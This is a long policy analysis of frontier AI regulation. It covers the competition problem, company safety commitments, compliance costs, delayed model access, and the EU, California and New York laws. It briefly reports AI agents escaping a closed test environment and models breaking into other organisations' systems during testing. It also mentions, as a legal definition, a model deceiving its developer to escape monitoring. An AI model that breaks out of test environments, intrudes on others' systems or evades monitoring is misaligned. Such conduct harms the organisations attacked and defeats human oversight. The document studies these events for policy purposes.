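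Few companies invite criticism this blunt, and Anthropic could have avoided it by not asking for the review. But METR's reason for agreeing is worrying. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the reassurance weakens with each new model, and METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The review also relied on material the public cannot see, including examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR could say it was unsatisfied, but it could not require Anthropic to make changes.

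### The competition problem

A developer that spends an extra two months on safety may lose customers, investors and staff to one that does not. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

Suppose two developers each earn 8 if both do the safety work. If only one does it, that developer earns 4 and the other earns 10. If neither does it, each earns 5. Skipping the work earns more whatever the rival does (10 against 8, or 5 against 4), so both developers skip it and earn 5, although both would have preferred 8. A joint promise to do the work doesn't change these earnings, but a fine of 3 for skipping it would make doing the work more profitable whatever the rival does (8 against 7, or 4 against 2).

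But the fine works only if it applies to both developers. If one is abroad and the law can't reach it, that developer carries on as before and earns 10, while the one that obeys earns 4. This is the defensible version of the worry that one country's law would only handicap its own companies. The worry applies less to Britain than to the United States, because Britain has no general-purpose developer to handicap.

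Companies' own safety frameworks reflect the pressure that competition puts on voluntary commitments. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic instead promised regular risk reports, including the ones that METR has reviewed. These may be more useful than a promise to pause that the company would never have kept. But the old promise was meant for a situation in which keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it as that situation approached.

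The numbers in the example leave out some reasons for restraint. A disaster would also hurt developers, and their employees can leave or complain in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios. Fortune reported a second pause in September, after agents again escaped a closed test environment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were "a good first step" but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

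In late November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, until January. The delay did not follow an incident. Its purpose was to improve the company's security and the alignment of its models. Amodei's essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse.

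Anthropic's six-week training delay is strong evidence that a company can restrain itself voluntarily despite competition. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as does all work at its rivals. The exact figure deserves little weight because it depends on the group's model of AI progress, and a short delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to protect its models from theft. Still, one company's restraint cannot give everyone else much more time, and no one outside Anthropic decides whether it has met its higher standard before training resumes.

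### Why companies ask for binding rules

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a statement on pacing AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). In the text quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed for pacing. The AI Daily Brief's headline slightly overstates this request, which someone could support without wanting to slow down yet.

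Amodei has since gone further and proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Developers would have to assess their risks and submit to testing and audits. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without people in control, and a broader policy would govern the pace of frontier AI development.

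The competition problem explains much of this. A developer that wants to be careful but fears falling behind should welcome a rule that makes its rivals careful too. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic has also said a pause would work only if the other leading companies joined and could credibly show that they had slowed down. Companies cannot easily arrange that among themselves, because they would have to show competitors their most secret work, and an agreement between rivals to hold back products may break competition law. A government inspector could check that each company had slowed down without revealing its secrets to the others.

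OpenAI's position has been less steady. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but in 2024 the company opposed S.B. 1047, arguing that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to strengthen its defences. That is an argument for some form of collective control, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to supporting any particular bill.

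Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The AI Daily Brief found merit in this criticism of the July statement, and in the complaint that AI companies were asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not believe Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine. He said Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

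Whether incumbents would gain depends on the rule. An audit that costs £5 million is trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a small competitor, although a threshold that exempts small developers removes most of that advantage. A ceiling on capability would hurt the leaders most, because it would stop them first and let others catch up. A limit on how fast each company may improve would tend to keep the leaders ahead. CSIS found that American states passed the bills that matched industry practice, which gives the critics some support. The companies may have accepted those laws because the laws required so little change.

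The proposal for embedded evaluators is harder to explain as self-interest, since the evaluators would learn the secrets of whichever company had the most to hide. Amodei's proposals would burden Anthropic if they became law, but he can make them knowing that Congress may never pass them. His support for a specific bill that included those burdens would be better evidence of his sincerity than an essay.

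## What legislating early may cost: outdated rules, slower innovation and delayed access

A law can be bad even if the leading developers want it. In 2024 the British government's two main concerns about legislating early were that the law might soon be out of date and that it might hold back innovation. By December 2026 ministers were also worried that foreign developers would keep their newest models out of Britain.

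### Outdated rules

Legislators must define what a law covers in words a court can apply, and they choose those words with current technology in mind. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 requires the police to get a warrant for an email that a provider has stored for 180 days or less, but lets them obtain older emails more easily. This was reasonable when storage was expensive and people downloaded the messages they wanted, because anything left on a server for six months looked abandoned. It made no sense once people kept years of mail online. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to change the rule, but the Senate did not pass the bill. The damage was limited, because a federal appeals court had already ruled in 2010 that the police needed a warrant for older emails too.

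Hardly anyone was defending the 180-day rule, but it survived because legislators seldom make time to fix a mildly harmful provision when they have more urgent business. A British government with a majority faces fewer obstacles than a reformer in Congress, but it is just as short of time.

AI tests go out of date much faster than email did. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that AI agents' success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises from Stanford University, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years. If Parliament had passed a law at the start of that period with extra duties for any model that scored above 50%, by the end the test could no longer have separated the most dangerous models from the merely good ones. Even specialists who can change their tests at will struggle to keep up. Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools beat AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

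This is a strong argument against writing a particular test into a statute, but a weaker one against having a statute at all, because Parliament can impose a general duty and leave the tests to someone else. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and it has outlasted most of the machinery it originally covered. Both sides of the British dispute accept that fixed rules may become outdated. In published evidence to a parliamentary committee, a government witness said that "static forms of regulation" might not suit future developments. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants a law, also thinks regulation must become more flexible.

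With general duties, a company may not know what the law requires until a regulator or a court decides. So drafters have to choose between precise rules that may soon be outdated and broad ones that may stay unclear for years.

The EU has already had to revise its AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) lists an amending regulation to simplify how the Act is implemented, dated 8 July 2026, just over two years after the original. This can be taken as proof that the EU legislated too soon, but a legislature can evidently also correct a recent law when enough governments and companies complain about it. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and the EU made it in under eight months, which is quick for a bloc of 27 countries.

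Roberta Romano, a professor at Yale Law School, has given a reason to fear late legislation too. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), she argued that legislators usually pass major financial laws during or just after a crisis, when nobody yet understands the causes. Under pressure to act, they take up existing proposals, whether or not these address what went wrong. The law is then hard to change, even when most people agree it should be.

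Her main example was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The House voted 423 to 3 and the Senate 99 to 0 for the final bill, about a month after WorldCom admitted its fraud. Romano had argued in 2005 that the research available at the time gave little support to several of the Act's main provisions. One section required companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check the assessment. Regulators repeatedly postponed the auditor's check for the smallest companies, but Congress did not permanently exempt them until 2010.

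If Romano is right, a government that waits for a disaster gets whatever draft is available, passed in weeks by MPs afraid to vote against it, rather than a better-informed law. This is a good reason to begin drafting and consulting while there is time to find the mistakes, but not quite a reason to pass the law early, since the government could hold a finished bill until it is needed. John Coffee of Columbia Law School replied to Romano in 2012 that the public often cares enough to overcome an industry's lobbying only during a crisis. In Coffee's view, a bill introduced in calm times may fail, or pass only once legislators have removed everything the industry dislikes. The two arguments are compatible, and together they favour having a considered text ready before anyone needs it. Both come from American finance, though, and British ministers have far more control over Parliament's timetable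 than a president has over that of Congress.

### Slower innovation

A legal duty can slow innovation by using up money and staff, delaying a finished product, or making managers too cautious to try something. The first effect is the easiest to estimate, and it looks small for frontier developers.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published one of the few public estimates of compliance costs in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025). He used several language models to estimate the work required by an early version of New York's RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $560,000. That is about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold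 above which California's S.B. 53 imposes its main duties, and less than 0.6% of the cost of a single $100 million training run.

The method is crude, and official forecasts of this kind have been badly wrong before. The US Securities and Exchange Commission expected the internal controls section of Sarbanes-Oxley to cost companies an average of about $91,000 a year. Members of an association of finance executives, surveyed in 2005, put the first-year cost at $4.4 million on average, 48 times as much. Their companies were larger than most, so the comparison exaggerates the error. But if the estimate for the RAISE Act were too low by the same factor, the cost would be $27 million. That would be a serious burden for the smallest company covered, at 5% of its revenue, but only 0.2% of revenue for OpenAI, which took in about $13 billion in 2025.

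Delay could cost a large developer much more than paperwork would. A company with revenue of $13 billion earns about $1.1 billion a month. If a new model would raise that by 10%, holding it back for a month would cost about $110 million, nearly 200 times Rinehart's highest figure. The burden of a frontier law therefore depends mostly on whether it can stop a company from releasing a finished model, and for how long. A disclosure law is cheap, and a testing law may be too if the tests take place while the company is still preparing its launch. Testing could be expensive if the developer has to wait in a queue.

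Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, compared AI testing with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Her opponents can also use the pharmaceutical comparison. In 1962 Congress required American drug companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the change had cut the number of new drugs each year by more than half. Critics pointed out that the number had begun to fall before 1962, and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless. Even so, few economists doubt that a demanding approval system keeps some good products off the market. Metreweli asked for a milder measure, which would give independent researchers access before release but would not require a regulator's approval.

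The testing itself need not cost much. Metreweli put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion a year and AISI's funding at £80 million. If the industry paid for all of AISI, the bill would equal 0.004% of that spending.

A law for developers with revenue above $500 million places no duties on a start-up that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model, though the start-up may pay a little indirectly if the developer raises its prices. The best-known European cost estimates, which people sometimes use to argue against frontier laws, concern high-risk applications, such as software for screening job applicants, and not frontier models. In 2021 researchers working for the European Commission estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. For a business with revenue of €2 million, that is between a tenth and a sixth of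 a year's revenue.

The claim that rules entrench incumbents rests on this difference between large and small firms. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, provides fairly good evidence for the claim. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared afterwards, and that the number of new apps fell by half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers after the GDPR, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated.

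The GDPR applies to tiny companies as well as to Google. An AI law with a high threshold would spare most firms of the kind that suffered under the GDPR, but it could still discourage a challenger from growing past the threshold. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied French companies, which face many extra labour rules once they have 50 employees. They found that companies just below 50 employees innovated less in response to new demand than other companies, and estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5%. A frontier developer has more to gain from growth than a French manufacturer does, so it is unlikely to stay small to avoid half a million dollars of paperwork, though it might do so to avoid a long wait before every release.

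Open-weight developers have a better reason to complain, because a duty to monitor every user, or to withdraw a model after release, would in effect ban open release and protect the large closed developers from their cheapest competitors. In a House of Lords debate in November 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), a member of the committee warned ministers against policies that would limit open-source development or exclude smaller innovators. The member also repeated the committee's call for mandatory safety tests on high-risk, high-impact models, and stressed that the tests should be proportionate. Testing before release is one of the few duties that an open-weight developer can meet as easily as a closed one.

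### Delayed access

In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, Reynolds said the difficulty would come if Britain took "a legal step" and as a result "lost access to the frontier models". According to Constantin, he thought proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying the problem was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. The Guardian reported that officials also feared that creating a regulator might end AISI's early access to American models.

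Reynolds was answering two proposals. The first was to slow down frontier AI, and his answer to it was well founded, since the companies that set the pace are in the United States and China. The second was to require independent testing before release, which Metreweli had asked developers the day before to accept as normal practice. A British testing law would be useful if it let the government find out what a model could do before British companies and criminals began using it, even if it didn't slow anyone's research.

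Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Britain treats most imports this way. Its laws set safety standards for cars and toys whether or not anyone makes them there, and foreign manufacturers meet those standards because they want the customers.

Whether a company complies or leaves depends on the terms. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. The service returned four weeks later, after the company had added privacy notices and an age check. In the same year Canada passed a law requiring large platforms to pay publishers for news, and Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. A company will probably comply if the demand costs little to meet and has a clear end, as in Italy.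 It has more reason to leave if the demand is expensive or larger countries might copy it. A two-week test resembles the Italian case more than the Canadian one, but an open-ended power to refuse release might not.

Byrne's argument is also weaker on national security than on commerce. Reynolds's best point, reported by Business Quarter, is his concern that Britain could lose the technology it needs to deal with the risks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). A hospital is in trouble if attackers can use the latest model to find flaws in its software and it cannot. Parliament could reduce this danger by letting security agencies and essential services use a model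 while it was still being tested, but an exemption would not help if the developer refused to deal with Britain at all.

The claim that no country can do this alone is harder to defend. The EU, California and New York have all passed frontier laws without waiting for an international agreement. The EU has a much larger market than Britain, and most of the leading American developers are based in California. New York has neither advantage, though it is in those developers' home country. But in October the British government had proposed a clause that, on Smith's reading, would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree common standards on transparency and independent verification, and has kept open the option of acting before the talks finish. He told Byrne's committee colleagues that some people in the leading labs had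 said intervention was needed, which makes it less likely that every developer would treat a testing duty as a reason to leave. However, those people may have meant global rules rather than British ones.

### What past releases show

The best evidence on delayed access is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Its researchers listed 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each release reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay or absence.

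| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app, but none for software developers | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release. Based on the percentages, about 41 were in the EU and 26 in the UK, so a model affected in both places seems to be counted twice. Regulation was the main cause in 56 cases, and nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

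These figures show that Reynolds's fear has some basis. Companies do hold models back because of regulation, and regulation was probably the main reason in most of these cases. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should consider such delays when they design AI rules. But Britain never had to wait for the public release of the highest-ranked model. That matters more to Reynolds's argument than the 7% figure, which counts a minor variant of an old model the same as a flagship.

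Data protection law caused most of the regulatory delays, especially its rules on training with personal data, and models that handle images, audio or video had more trouble than those that handle text. The EU had more delays than the UK, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI attributes this to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators who took longer to clarify how the law applied to language models. If that is right, companies were reacting to uncertainty as well as to the duties themselves, and a vague law with a regulator slow to clarify it would delay access most. Delays became less common as regulators explained what they wanted, but companies were also becoming more commercial and had more to gain from selling everywhere.

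The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. This offers limited reassurance because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study period ended. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later.

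The judgements about causes are also uncertain. Companies rarely explain a delay in full, and a company that dislikes a law has a motive to blame it for a launch that would have been late anyway. A company might also choose not to disclose a legal problem. Because the study uses the United States as its comparison, it cannot detect when a law makes a developer delay or weaken a model everywhere.

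A testing law would pose a different problem from data protection law. Under data protection law, a developer that trained on personal data without a lawful basis may have to change how it built the model, or at least persuade a regulator that it need not. A testing law would require the developer to hand over the model and wait for a result, and the law can limit the wait. None of the 375 releases shows how companies respond to an enforced legal duty to let a government test a model before release, so the 11% and 7% figures cannot be used to predict the effects of such a law.

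One can still put a rough upper limit on the cost of a short delay. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could raise annual British output by up to a further £38 billion each year. If a testing law delayed all of these gains by a month, annual output would be about £3.2 billion lower, which is roughly 0.1% of the economy and 40 times AISI's budget. The true figure is probably far lower, because most businesses take much longer than a month to adopt a new model and can use the previous one meanwhile. It would be close to zero if AISI finished its tests before the American launch, as it often does now. Losing access permanently would cost vastly more, so the probability of that matters more than the likely length of a delay.

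That probability depends heavily on the US government. GovAI concludes that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is. In July 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pointed to US restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. A British law might give the US government another reason to restrict exports, and ministers who deal with that government every week may know more about the risk than outsiders do. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time of the June export ban or the launch of Mythos 5.1 without AISI.

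## What the first binding laws require and how they have worked

The EU, California and New York passed laws without waiting for the evidence that British ministers wanted. The laws differ greatly in strength, and only two of the three are enforceable by December 2026.

| Law | Who must comply | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |
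| California's S.B. 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies as in California | The state attorney general, alongside a new oversight office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

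On OpenAI's 2025 revenue, the largest EU fine would be about $390 million. The company earned the Californian maximum about every 40 minutes.

### How the EU added general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put duties on risky ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they have no single use.

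The bill then went to the Council, which represents national governments, and to the European Parliament. The Council added general-purpose AI to its version in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted its own approach to these models, which its paper *Artificial intelligence act* calls a "layered approach". A Council note from the final negotiations records that both bodies wanted to share responsibility among the companies involved.

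France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Negotiators settled the question in the first 22 hours of talks in December 2023, and the Brussels news service Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach had prevailed.

If the EU had passed the Commission's draft unchanged in 2022, its new AI law would have contained nothing about the models that mattered most. That supports the British worry about legislating too soon. But because a bill was already under discussion, the negotiators could agree on rules for these models about a year after ChatGPT appeared. A government that started drafting only when ChatGPT appeared would probably have taken longer.

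### The EU duties and the code of practice

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork.

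The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must then test the model for dangerous capabilities, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The harms include cyber-attacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

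These duties are general. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Google said it would sign but warned that the regulation could stifle innovation, as The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) reports. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act.

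Although Meta refused to sign, the Act still requires it to show in some other way that it meets the same duties, whereas a company that refused to sign the Seoul commitments had no duties to meet. However, the AI Office could only engage with developers informally for the first year, and it must wait until August 2027 to supervise models that were on the market before the duties began.

### Four months of enforcement

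Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, access and evaluate a model, order corrections, restrict the model's sale and fine the developer. Ignoring a request for information is itself punishable (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). Further rules, in force since 10 August, cover the technical means of access and the appointment of independent experts (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

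These powers are much stronger than AISI's, but the AI Office has fewer people to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), compared with more than 100 technical specialists at AISI. Earlier in the year, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office.

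The first test of the EU's AI Act came before its enforcement powers took effect. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and on 31 July Anthropic said that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Both companies informed EU officials, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). But Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. He also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

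The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been "very cooperative" until August, but that it wrote the requests on the assumption that companies had used the year to prepare. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

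OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, drawing on Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). This is the clearest known case of a frontier law adding something to voluntary cooperation. AISI, by contrast, can only ask again when it finds a company's answers inadequate.

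According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not fined either company over the incidents or found that either broke the law.

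It may never do so, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covered the incidents, since both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The answer could depend on whether the models were already on sale and on what the companies were testing. A company could also object that the incidents happened before the Commission had the power to impose fines.

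If the exemption applies, it will be the best evidence so far that early legislation can miss the real risk. In 2023, negotiators wrote most of the rules for models that a company offers to customers. Three years later, models were breaking into other organisations' computers before release. Drafters starting in 2026 would be very unlikely to overlook this. Still, even with a gap, the law has given the Commission a way to demand answers, and the EU can amend it.

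### What the simplification package changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 because compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes this to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory arrangements. Companies were about to face duties before the standards for meeting them were ready.

The main change postponed the rules on high-risk uses. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will now apply to uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The package also gives lighter duties to companies with fewer than 750 employees and small enough turnover or assets. It replaces companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support staff in learning about it.

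Not all the changes were concessions to business. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child abuse material, if the company designed them for this or failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The changes also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model.

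None of the eight changes the law firm Orrick highlights reduces the duties on developers of general-purpose models, and enforcement of those duties began on schedule. The delayed part of the Act applies to a very large number of businesses and depends on 27 national governments, while the part closest to a frontier law applies to a few dozen companies at most and has one enforcer. The record therefore supports the British ministers' 2023 warning much more strongly for the delayed part than for the other.

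### California from S.B. 1047 to S.B. 53

California began with a far more demanding bill, S.B. 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model covered, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

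Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where people used a model, so strict standards would apply even to basic functions. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting.

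Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts, who published it in June 2025. They treated disclosure as a way to produce the missing evidence. Their recommendations included independent outside testing, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting adverse events. Wiener's next bill, S.B. 53, adopted much of this, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to CSIS, the legislature added mandatory outside testing in July but removed it before the final vote, so developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

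Under S.B. 53, a developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company, normally every three months. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks get legal protection.

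S.B. 53 does not resolve Newsom's first two objections. It still singles out large models, adding a revenue threshold that exempts small developers from most of its requirements, and it still does not account for where people use the model. The difference is that its duties are lighter, which suggests that the weight of the duties mattered more to Newsom than his veto message implied. That would be a reasonable position, since a disclosure law that covers the wrong models does much less damage than a ban on releasing them.

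### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar course in less time. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed the ban, cut the penalties by 90% and brought most of the text into line with S.B. 53.

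New York's law still differs from California's. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and the state's Department of Financial Services will have an oversight office that publishes annual reports. California assigned its emergency office to receive incident reports but created no specialist regulator. New York has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections, according to CSIS.

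### What the narrowing gained and lost

The most obvious gain is that the new laws passed. S.B. 1047 divided the industry and failed, while Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53 before it became law. The new laws also cost little to comply with and require little technical judgement from regulators. S.B. 1047 would have left a court to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk when there were no agreed tests for it. Newsom's demand for better evidence was strongest on this point.

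S.B. 53 also gives legal force to promises that developers could previously break without penalty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model. Under S.B. 53 the accusation was an allegation of breaking the law, whereas a year earlier it would have been a matter of OpenAI's reputation. Developers can reduce the risk of such allegations by writing their frameworks loosely.

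The greatest loss is that neither state requires a developer to make its models safe. A company that sets a high tolerance for risk, publishes it and keeps to it can still comply fully. It can also weaken its commitments later. S.B. 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise about training more capable models in February 2026, because a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes such changes public and leaves customers, employees and legislators to decide whether they object.

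California's S.B. 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal injured nobody, so the law probably did not require a report, and any report would have gone to California, not Australia.

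The states also dropped mandatory outside audits. Without them, the attorney general may have to rely on whistleblowers, or on the developer's own account, to discover that a published report is wrong. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that has tested its models badly may sincerely believe what it publishes. Illinois kept mandatory audits in its bill, so its experience may eventually show whether the other two states were right to drop them.

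### Congress and the override dispute

Most leading developers are American, so a federal law would matter more than any of these. But for much of the past two years, Congress argued more about whether such a law should override state laws than about what it should require.

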